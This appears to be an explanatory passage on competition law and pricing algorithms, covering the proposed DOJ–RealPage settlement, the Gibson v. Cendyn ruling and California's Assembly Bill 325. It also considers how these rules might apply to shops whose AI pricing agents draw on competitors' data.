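RealPage and the government proposed a settlement in November 2025. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says the settlement is meant to keep competitors' sensitive information out of rent calculations and end practices that align rents. REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software* reports that RealPage would redesign or remove the features that limited rent decreases, stop surveying landlords for sensitive data, and accept a monitor. Its models could no longer estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. ProPublica reported that the settlement needed a judge's approval.

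These terms mostly restrict what information the program may use and what it may do, so a monitor can check compliance without working out what each landlord believes about the others. An operator could restrict AI agents in a similar way by keeping competitors' unpublished prices and sales figures out of any memory the agents share.

Competitors don't break competition law merely by using the same pricing software. In August 2025, a federal appeals court in *Gibson v. Cendyn* rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same program. The hotel guests who sued had dropped the argument that the hotels agreed with one another, and the court found that the separate licences didn't restrain competition.

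California has since passed a law specifically on such programs. Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as a method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other commercial terms. It prohibits using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing anyone into adopting the prices it recommends. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because a complaint under the state's main competition statute need only make an agreement plausible and doesn't have to rule out independent action.

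Ten shops that rent the same language model might meet California's definition if the model looks up their competitors' prices before recommending a price. But they would break the law only if they had agreed to restrain trade or if somebody had coerced them. If the model gives all ten the same advice and each shop decides for itself whether to take it, a claimant would need further evidence of an agreement, which messages between the shops' agents could provide.
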